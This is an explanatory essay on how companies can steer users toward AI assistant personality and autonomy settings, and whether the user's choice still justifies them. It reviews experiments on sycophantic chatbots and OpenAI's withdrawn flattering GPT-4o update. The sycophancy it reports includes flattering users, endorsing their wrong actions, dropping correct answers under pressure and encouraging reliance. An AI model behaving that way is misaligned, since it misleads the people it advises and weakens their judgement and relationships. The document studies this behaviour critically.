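# How companies can steer users' choice of autonomy settings in AI assistants, and whether the choice still counts

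## What an autonomy setting is, and why the user's choice is meant to justify it

An autonomy setting is any control, whether or not it is labelled as one, that determines how far an AI assistant defers to a user, challenges them or protects their independence. The companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude decide how they behave by default, including how warm they sound, how readily they agree and whether they speak up about a weak plan. Many companies also let users change some of this behaviour, which is called configurability. One proposal goes further and would have each user choose the idea of personal autonomy that the assistant respects. The usual justification for an autonomy setting, and for what the assistant does under it, is that the user chose it.

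A hypothetical user, Mara, works in a hospital's accounts department. She tells her AI assistant that she wants to hand in her notice on Friday and open a bakery, and asks what it thinks. Even an assistant built to respect her autonomy could answer in quite different ways, because philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own.

On a procedural account, Mara's choice is her own because of how she made it, regardless of what she chose. She had the relevant facts, thought it over, and still stands behind it. An assistant using this account would ask how long she has wanted to leave and whether Friday has to do with a bad week. It would check that she knows how many months her savings will last. If she still wants to go, it would help her write the letter.

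On a substantive account, whether Mara's choice is autonomous also depends on what she chooses or values. On this view, some choices can't be fully a person's own however carefully she makes them, such as calmly deciding to live in servility. The assistant would therefore consider the consequences of quitting. If the bakery plan would leave Mara dependent on a partner who will then make all her decisions, the assistant would press her on that, even if she has been thinking about the plan for a year.

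On a relational account, whether a choice is her own depends partly on her social conditions. The people around her must treat her as entitled to decide, and she must be able to refuse without someone punishing her. The assistant would therefore ask whether her manager is pushing her out and who else she has talked to. It would also be wary of becoming the only one she consults.

Another answer tells Mara that she is brave, the bakery sounds wonderful and she should trust her gut. This is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts warrant. Under a low-challenge setting, the assistant mostly agrees, validates and avoids criticism. To Mara, the sycophantic answer can look a lot like respect for her autonomy, since the procedural assistant might also end up helping with the letter, but the procedural assistant would ask her questions first.

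### Steering the choice of setting

Steering means influencing which setting a user ends up with. A company can do this through the order of a menu, a preselected option, or onboarding, the screens and questions a new user sees before or during first use. If the app asks Mara on her first day whether she would like "a supportive friend" or "a harsh critic", and she taps the friend, the wording has steered her. If the assistant later talks her out of resigning, that is influence through its answers rather than steering.

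The separation is worth keeping because Mara can read an answer and ask for reasons or ignore it, whereas a setting affects every answer and she may have forgotten that she ever picked one. Since November 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a change of personality in ChatGPT has applied immediately to every chat, including those already under way. Mara might pick a chatty style in spring while asking about sourdough and still have it in autumn when she asks about her job.

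Some cases fall between the two. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its announcement of a new model, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could offer during a conversation to update a user's tone preferences if the user seemed to be asking for a certain style. The offer appears among ChatGPT's answers, but it counts as steering because accepting it changes the setting. Such steering isn't necessarily bad, since someone who keeps asking for shorter replies may welcome the suggestion.

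### The nearest controls in real products

No major product appears to label a control "autonomy", so evidence about how people would use one has to come from controls over tone and challenge, experiments with chatbots, and comparable settings elsewhere. ChatGPT's tone controls are among the closest equivalents on the market.

OpenAI introduced preset personalities for ChatGPT earlier in 2025, including Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. On 12 November 2025, it renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. On 19 December, it added controls that let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) traced these controls to the outcry when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and struck users as less friendly. OpenAI gave a similar account when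 it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that feedback from people who preferred that model's warmth had directly shaped the next releases and the added customisation options.

OpenAI still offers both sets of controls, but in March 2026 it withdrew the Nerdy preset and moved the people who had selected it to the default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Its help page on personalities now lists Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* still lists the same four finer controls, each with the choices More, Default and Less. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a Spanish consumer guide, covers eight other assistants, including Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok. According to the guide, some have permanent settings while others respond better to written instructions.

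These settings control tone. Users who pick one aren't explicitly choosing between ideas of autonomy, and OpenAI doesn't claim they are. OpenAI says a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and doesn't change the assistant's abilities or safety rules.

Even so, the presets affect more than tone. OpenAI recommends Friendly to people who want a sounding board, and describes it as pointing out trade-offs, asking the occasional clarifying question and giving "guidance aimed at helping users make their own decisions". That is fairly close to the procedural answer to Mara. Candid calls out risks and gaps, and OpenAI suggests it for checking plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way". Pointing out the hole in Mara's bakery budget is surely more than a matter of style. None of the presets resembles the relational answer.

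The company's sample replies show the same mixture. In the example, a user worries that a friend read a message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and asks whether this is overthinking. The Default reply begins with "it's totally normal to start spiraling a bit". The Friendly, Professional and Candid replies all open with some version of "probably" or "yes". The Efficient reply is blunter: "You are assuming intent from silence." OpenAI wrote or picked these samples to advertise differences in style, so they are weak evidence of how the presets behave in daily use. But a user who switched presets would notice a change in how directly the assistant answered.

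The finer controls are less clearly autonomy settings. More warmth is supposed to make ChatGPT sound "more sincere and kind", and less warmth is supposed to make replies emotionally neutral without making them shorter or less complete. Going by those descriptions, Mara could turn warmth up or down and hear the same things about her savings, though experiments would be needed to check this. There is no equivalent control for disagreement. If she wants more of it, she has to choose Candid, write a standing instruction, or ask the assistant in the conversation to argue against her.

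A preset can involve training as well as written instructions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a post about why the company's models had started talking about goblins, includes part of the Nerdy preset. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company supplies ahead of the user's messages, told the model to be a playful mentor and to promote critical thinking. OpenAI had also trained its models to play the part by rewarding suitably nerdy answers, but the reward signal happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

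As mentions of goblins became more common in training under the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. So people who had never opened the personality menu got a little of a style that OpenAI had trained for people who chose it. Occasional mentions of goblins are harmless, and the investigation concerned verbal tics, so it doesn't show whether agreeableness would spread in the same way. But it does make it harder to assume that training for one setting affects only the users who choose it.

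### The case for letting users choose

OpenAI has argued more than once, and reasonably, for letting users configure its assistant. *The power of personalized AI* (January 2025) describes ChatGPT as a tool that users can personalise within OpenAI's usage policies. It says the assistant is there to help people learn and work, not to "tell you what, or how, to think", and that people "can decide for themselves where they want to go". A scientist may want something like a lab assistant, while someone caring for an elderly relative may want a supportive tone. Two people's versions may respond very differently, and OpenAI says it intends this.

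In the same post, OpenAI wrote that customisation works best when users can also find out why ChatGPT responds as it does, and it pointed them to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. So the company's case for customisation rests partly on users knowing what they are getting.

OpenAI has also offered configurability as a remedy for flattery. In spring 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it said had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company announced several responses, including more personalisation features to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. This would help users who dislike flattery, but those who like it could use the same control to get more of it.

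Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post for the November 2025 launch, that no single manner can suit all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. Some want neutral, direct replies, others want empathy, and most want each at different times. She wrote that millions of different versions of ChatGPT would be far better than "us deciding what one version of intelligence should look or sound ...".

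But she also imagined being able to edit her husband's traits. She might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but she thought that would be a bad idea because the best people in our lives also challenge us. She thought the same should go for AI. She wanted to balance what people say they want in the moment with what they want from AI over time, and her colleagues were still debating where to draw the line to favour "long-term value over short-term satisfaction".

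That is a significant admission from someone defending user choice. If Mara's pick on a bad evening can differ from what she wants over the years, it is imperfect evidence of what she wants. In the post, Simo doesn't say who should decide when the two differ. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* covered the launch alongside reports that some users had already formed unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Simo also acknowledged this risk but called such cases extremely rare.

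### The legitimacy argument

Neither post sets out a formal argument, but the reasoning behind "the user chose it" can be put in three premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what autonomy is and what respecting it requires.
2. A company should not settle that disagreement on its users' behalf.
3. A user's own free and informed choice can settle it for that user.

It follows that when Mara has freely and knowingly chosen a setting, the assistant may act on it without anyone having to prove that the setting reflects the right theory of autonomy. The argument is attractive because philosophers are unlikely to agree on a theory soon, and the assistant has to respond to Mara in the meantime.

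The first premise seems sound. Thoughtful people could defend any of the first three answers to Mara, and commenters on Simo's post disagreed in much the same way. One, who had come to see ChatGPT as something like a friend, hoped the new version would lean "more toward autonomy and adult agency than paternalism". Another rejected the comparison with a husband, arguing that people should push back but a tool should be consistent, and that pushback from a model can become paternalism when there is work to finish. Neither view is unreasonable, though two comments are weak evidence of what 800 million users think.

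OpenAI accepts the second premise only in part. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argued against AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet the Model Spec has a top tier of rules, called root level, that nothing in a conversation can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. On a relational account, this section protects Mara's autonomy whether or not she would have chosen it. That month's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also promised that the company would not allow the use of its models for "undermining human autonomy", but the meaning of that promise depends on which account of autonomy one holds.

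A defender can reply that a company may set a floor against serious harm and leave everything above it to the user. That seems right, but it narrows the premise, because the company still decides where the floor lies and which options to offer. Someone also has to guide users, since Simo reported that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a long list of settings.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is plausible because it requires the choice to be "free and informed". A patient's signature authorises an operation only if she knew what the surgeon was going to do and nobody had pressured her into signing. Suppose Mara's assistant is on a low-challenge setting when she asks about her job. She may have compared the options and decided that she gets enough criticism at work. Or she may have tapped the first friendly-sounding button on the day she signed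 up, or never have seen the menu. The company could have the same setting on record in each case, so the record alone doesn't establish whether her choice was free and informed.

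## Which assistants people choose when they can compare them

If most users of an assistant are on a low-challenge setting, the company may have steered them there, or they may simply like it. Measuring the effect of steering requires knowing what people choose without it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to chatbots without knowing what instructions each one has been given. Participants in these experiments judged assistants they had just talked to and did not use a settings menu, so they knew more about their options than someone picking "Friendly" from a list.

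### Three assistants without labels

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an unsteered choice. The researchers asked 500 US adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then had a short conversation with each of three assistants, labelled Models A, B and C. The sycophantic one supported the person's views, the neutral one laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the person's views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and formatting, and the researchers randomised which letter went with which style. At the end, participants said which model they would most want to keep talking to.

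A majority of participants, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic assistant, which took their side. Random choice would have given it a third. The other 45.4% chose either the neutral assistant or the challenging one, which argued with them. The paper's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even three-way split, implies that one of these two got about 25% of the votes and the other about 20%, so at least about a fifth of participants preferred the challenging assistant.

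People who chose the sycophantic assistant were much more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. People seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant for how the conversation felt, rather than because they believed its advice was better.

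Ibrahim and colleagues count any active affirmation of a user's views as sycophancy, whether or not the facts support it. Some participants were presumably right about their situations, so an assistant that agreed with them was also right. Participants who voted for the sycophantic model were therefore choosing affirmation, but they didn't necessarily want to hear anything false.

The researchers conclude that offering a choice of personalities or styles is unlikely to be enough to deal with sycophancy. That seems fair, since most participants chose the sycophantic option. Their claim that giving users a choice doesn't reduce their preference for sycophancy is harder to support, because every participant had a choice and there was no group without one for comparison.

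### Three weeks with the same assistant

In another of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. People with an assistant were to have twelve conversations about matters such as relationships, careers and personal habits. They couldn't switch assistants, so the study measured the effects of keeping a sycophantic assistant, not who would choose one.

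People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by their assistant from the beginning, and the feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. The growth was small in both groups, but it happened even though the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The effect size, d, was 0.25, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of their scores. Researchers usually call a value around 0.2 small.

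The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They didn't spend measurably less time with other people. The researchers think people compared the AI with their friends and family, and found real company less satisfying the closer the AI came to making them feel equally understood. In their analysis, the narrower gap between the AI and friends and family accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

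These downsides are modest. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it deserves less weight than their main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups didn't differ on two of those main outcomes, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people. Emotional well-being didn't differ between the three kinds of assistant either. The shift in where people would turn for advice was clearer. The sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the AI, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

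Even a modest harm matters if the person choosing can't see it. In session after session, participants found the sycophantic conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Someone who also enjoys dinner at a friend's house slightly less has little reason to connect that to the conversations. Mara wouldn't notice this harm in three short trial conversations, and it is especially important on a relational account of autonomy because it concerns the people she might otherwise talk to about her job.

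### When people like the answer that misleads them

Feeling understood is different from being encouraged in a mistake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people in conflict with someone else, where affirmation can do more obvious damage.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

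Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how sycophantic answers affect users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower. Among participants who also wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic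 one.

People still preferred the sycophantic responses that had this effect. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. The sycophantic version would look like the better product to a company that had only those ratings.

Cheng and colleagues, though, compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the person had done. They had no neutral condition, because participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in apologies may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from affirmation making them less so. Each person also saw only one kind of answer, so the preference is a difference in ratings between groups rather than a choice anyone made.

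In one experiment relevant to controls like ChatGPT's warmth setting, the researchers varied tone separately from content. Some people read a warm, human-like reply, and others read a neutral, machine-like one with the same verdict. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A control that changed only warmth might therefore have little effect on Mara's judgement, while one that changed how much the assistant agreed with her could have a large effect. The experiment doesn't show whether warmth controls in real products also change the content.

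People may also struggle to recognise sycophancy. Stanford (2026) reported that participants in the research called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said users know that models flatter them, but not that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Comparing assistants side by side, which most users never do, may help, since the people who picked the challenging assistant in the three-way choice often did so for its objectivity.

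### More flattery than the market offers

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), however, found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people do not always choose the most flattering assistant. They gave about 1,500 people in the United States ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. For example, participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, decided how much to give a stranger, or estimated a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final decision right away or first discussed it for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots.

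The researchers designed the first chatbot to be about as sycophantic as ordinary consumer products. They gave the second the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Of the considerations the first chatbot raised, 62% favoured the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the second.

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. They didn't know how the chatbots differed. They had some reason to answer honestly, because they knew the researchers would act on one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants (economists call this an incentivised choice).

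Extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The last result is statistically weak, and all three differences are tiny. For comparison, about 65% of answers favoured keeping the same chatbot, and using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised demand by about 5.6 points. The safest reading is that people did not want extra sycophancy, rather than that they disliked it.

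Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether companies were already selling models more sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind leading consumer products as of September 2026. All of the models raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the experiment's extra-sycophantic one. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers first replies about economic decisions, so it is weaker evidence of how these models respond to someone describing a break-up.

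Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who started out leaning in opposite directions closer together. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of its size among people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow, which is what should happen if a chatbot reinforces whatever people already think. The extra-sycophantic chatbot hardly changed the gap.

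Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even slanted advice contains information. An assistant that mostly supports a user's plan may still mention a fact the user missed, and someone who expects flattery can discount it. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. The second pattern might have other explanations, since frequent and infrequent users differ in many ways.

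### How both sets of findings can hold

The experiments compared different levels of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between a sycophantic assistant and two that withheld affirmation. Ordinary models tend to affirm users, so the researchers had to add a second step to remove leftover validation from the neutral assistant's replies. Participants had no option to choose an ordinary assistant. Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving chatbot with one that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. In both studies, people preferred a fair amount of agreement to little or none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary level of agreement with greater agreement, and didn't test anything less agreeable.

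These findings would make sense if an assistant's popularity rises with how much it agrees with users, up to a point, and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. If so, people can prefer a sycophantic assistant to a challenging one without wanting an even more sycophantic one.

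Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one assistant. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. The baseline had no special instructions, and the other two versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers first tested them on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

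They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. Participants rated the objective version lowest. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also trusted it less than the baseline. But the baseline and the two sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart with a similar result, in which a default chatbot performed much like an affirming one.

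Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between reliability and ratings the "accuracy-approval gap". They note that people didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The experiment measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so participants who rated the sycophantic version highly hadn't watched it abandon a correct answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. If tone was the problem, a company might be able to make a challenging assistant more popular without making it agree more. In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final drafts didn't detectably differ, so the less popular assistant wasn't clearly more useful, at least for this fairly easy task.

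The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A person working out a tax bill mainly wants the right number, and an assistant that praises their first guess makes it harder to find. After an argument with their sister, the same person may want to feel understood, and can reasonably count that as a benefit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants more often asked to talk to the AI about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often about moral ones. The two economists accept that sycophancy could entrench people's choices more in matters closer to their identity.

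An ordinary chatbot drew people away from their first leaning in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, while a similarly agreeable one hardened people in their quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study. Both results could hold, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. Cheng and colleagues' comparison can't show whether people would have been readier to apologise if they had consulted nobody. An agreeable assistant could be better than no advice and worse than a franker assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's results allow for this, since making their chatbot more agreeable removed most of its influence on people's decisions.

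For a company offering settings, the comparison that matters may therefore be between an ordinary assistant and a challenging one. If the ordinary version already agrees with people as much as they want, a separate "flattering" option would appeal to few additional people. The 54.6% figure is a rough guide at best, because it came from one three-way choice about personal advice, and adding an ordinary assistant might have taken votes from any of the three.

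### Choosing in the moment and choosing on reflection

Research in psychology and behavioural economics supports Simo's distinction between what people want in the moment and what they want over time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews this research and reports that judgements people make in the moment "can differ systematically" from those they make after reflecting, learning more or living with the consequences. Quick judgements tend to rely on whatever is easy to notice, such as how fluent an answer sounds, while slower ones can account for how things turned out and what else the person might have done.

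*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the extent to which a person still supports an outcome when they look back on it with the preferences they have by then. The paper writes this score as D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T. The score depends on T. For example, Mara might be grateful for her agreeable assistant a week after resigning, regret it when her savings run low, and be grateful again when the bakery makes a profit.

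By this standard, all the preferences in these experiments are momentary ones:

- The 500 people who compared three assistants chose immediately after brief conversations. They had more information than most users, but they hadn't acted on any advice.
- The three-week study followed some of the consequences, but its participants had only one assistant each and never chose between them. Their ratings after each session were a series of momentary judgements.
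- Participants in the conflict experiments rated a chatbot soon after a single reply or conversation. None of them had yet seen how the other person would respond to an apology, or to not getting one.
- The same-or-different choice of chatbot had a possible consequence, which makes it more serious than a rating, but people still made it right after the decision. In the investment task, they would learn what their money had earned a year later.
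- Participants in the accuracy-approval study rated their assistant after discussing policy with it, without learning how it behaved under factual pressure.

Some evidence hints that people might choose differently on reflection. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they looked for when seeking advice, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but wanted practical information about equally from both. Yet when a different group could try three assistants, they mostly picked the one that made them feel understood.

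This could mean that people are betraying their considered view, or equally that they didn't know what they would like until they tried it. What people say about their own preferences isn't always reliable, even when they have had time to think. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted an AI's help with writing, but their actual choices had almost nothing to do with urgency and depended most on how much effort the task would take. Neither a survey answer in favour of truthfulness nor a quick vote for the agreeable assistant can therefore substitute for a reflective choice.

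A better test would let people use both an agreeable and a challenging assistant for some weeks, tell them how each had affected their decisions and relationships, and then ask which they wanted to keep. Ibrahim and colleagues propose part of this, calling for research into whether telling users about an assistant's style, prompting them to reflect, or warning them about later effects would change what they prefer. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because weeks with an agreeable assistant might have given someone a taste for agreement. That possibility is a philosophical problem for any attempt to justify a setting by the user's choice.

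## Why companies can gain from flattering settings

A company earns more when more of its users are on a supportive setting if that setting makes conversations feel better, enjoyable conversations bring people back more often, and returning users bring in more money. This is true even if nobody at the company likes flattery. There is good evidence that an assistant's style changes how a conversation feels, some evidence that the feeling affects whether people return, and very little public evidence on how much a returning user is worth.

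### From a pleasant conversation to revenue

In one of their shorter studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. People rated the sycophantic assistant higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for validating them and recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice. These effects are fairly large for a change in instructions, but a preset such as Friendly is probably a milder change, so its effect may be smaller.

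It is harder to show that a better feeling brings people back, because most experiments only ask people what they would do. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot. In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the sycophantic assistant's effect on where people would turn for advice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used real conversations, many of them from very heavy users. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. But the romantic messages may not have caused this, since people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to reach that point.

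Returning users can bring in money through subscriptions or advertising. Someone who rarely opens an assistant has little reason to keep paying for it, so a higher return rate should help subscriptions, although companies publish little about how much. Long conversations are less clearly profitable. According to Sacra, an investor-research firm, OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on running its models in 2025, and a subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve the more they chat. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has more reason to bring people back than to keep them talking.

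Advertising ties income to use more directly. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced a test of ads in the United States for adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would stay ad-free. The test began in February, and by late October the company was extending ads to a total of 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

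OpenAI's income from ChatGPT ads has grown quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* put it at an annualised $100 million in March, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave $1 billion for the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief gave figures of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday peak of 30 November. An annualised figure scales recent income up to a full year, so a shopping peak inflates it. Ads were a small part of OpenAI's business in the summer, when Sacra put its total annualised revenue at $40 billion.

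Advertisers can pay when an ad appears or when someone clicks on it, according to an OpenAI help page, so each return visit is another chance to earn money. But OpenAI's January announcement ruled out ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics during the test, so the conversations in which people most want support may earn the least. A user who comes for comfort after a bad day might earn the company more by returning later to ask for a recipe.

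### How a flattering update passed OpenAI's tests

The best public evidence about actual return rates comes from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The update changed the default model rather than a setting, but OpenAI tested it the way a company could test a settings menu. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) covered it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

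The flattery began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

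Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users and compare what they do. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important metric at OpenAI.

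The company also had a team called Model Behavior, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tried out new models in what staff called a "vibe check". One member said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said, more mildly, that some expert testers felt something was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company's release process also had no test for sycophancy.

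OpenAI acknowledged that it had launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic. The rollback removed the worst version but left a flattering one as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

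*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) distinguishes two sources of sycophancy. People who rate answers reward affirmation, and a developer whose revenue depends on retention has a further reason to encourage it. Both seem to have mattered here. Users' ratings pushed the model toward agreement in training, and the fact that users came back daily then counted in its favour when OpenAI decided whether to release it, so this could happen without anyone intending to build a flattering model. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

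The episode shows that a more sycophantic model can have a higher return rate, but not that sycophancy was the cause. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and some people may have come back for those. Neither OpenAI nor the employees said how much higher HH's return rate was.

### A target of 5% more daily users

GPT-5 seemed less friendly to users than GPT-4o, but it was also safer because it validated them less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

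OpenAI expanded its set of personalities a few weeks later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the company hoped this control would keep users coming back. The timing is consistent with the target having led to the new presets but doesn't establish it, since OpenAI had already promised a choice of default personalities in April. Users had asked for warmth, and giving it to them also served the target.

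In December, Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reported that he called it a critical time for ChatGPT and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* listed personalisation among the things he wanted to improve, and Turley talked about making the assistant feel "more intuitive and personal". OpenAI was evidently willing to delay advertising income to make people like the product more. A company in that position can have a strong reason to care about how many users return long before it knows how much money each of them will bring in.

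### How a sign-up test can favour flattery

Ordinary product tests can lead a company to steer people toward a flattering setting without anyone planning it. In an invented example, 62% of users on an assistant's supportive setting return within a week, compared with 58% of users on other settings. The company tests two sign-up flows on a million new users each. 40% of people end up on the supportive setting under flow A, compared with 55% under flow B, which puts that option first.

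| | Flow A | Flow B |
|---|---|---|
| Users on the supportive setting | 40% | 55% |
| Returning users on the supportive setting | 0.40 × 62% = 24.8% | 0.55 × 62% = 34.1% |
| Returning users on other settings | 0.60 × 58% = 34.8% | 0.45 × 58% = 26.1% |
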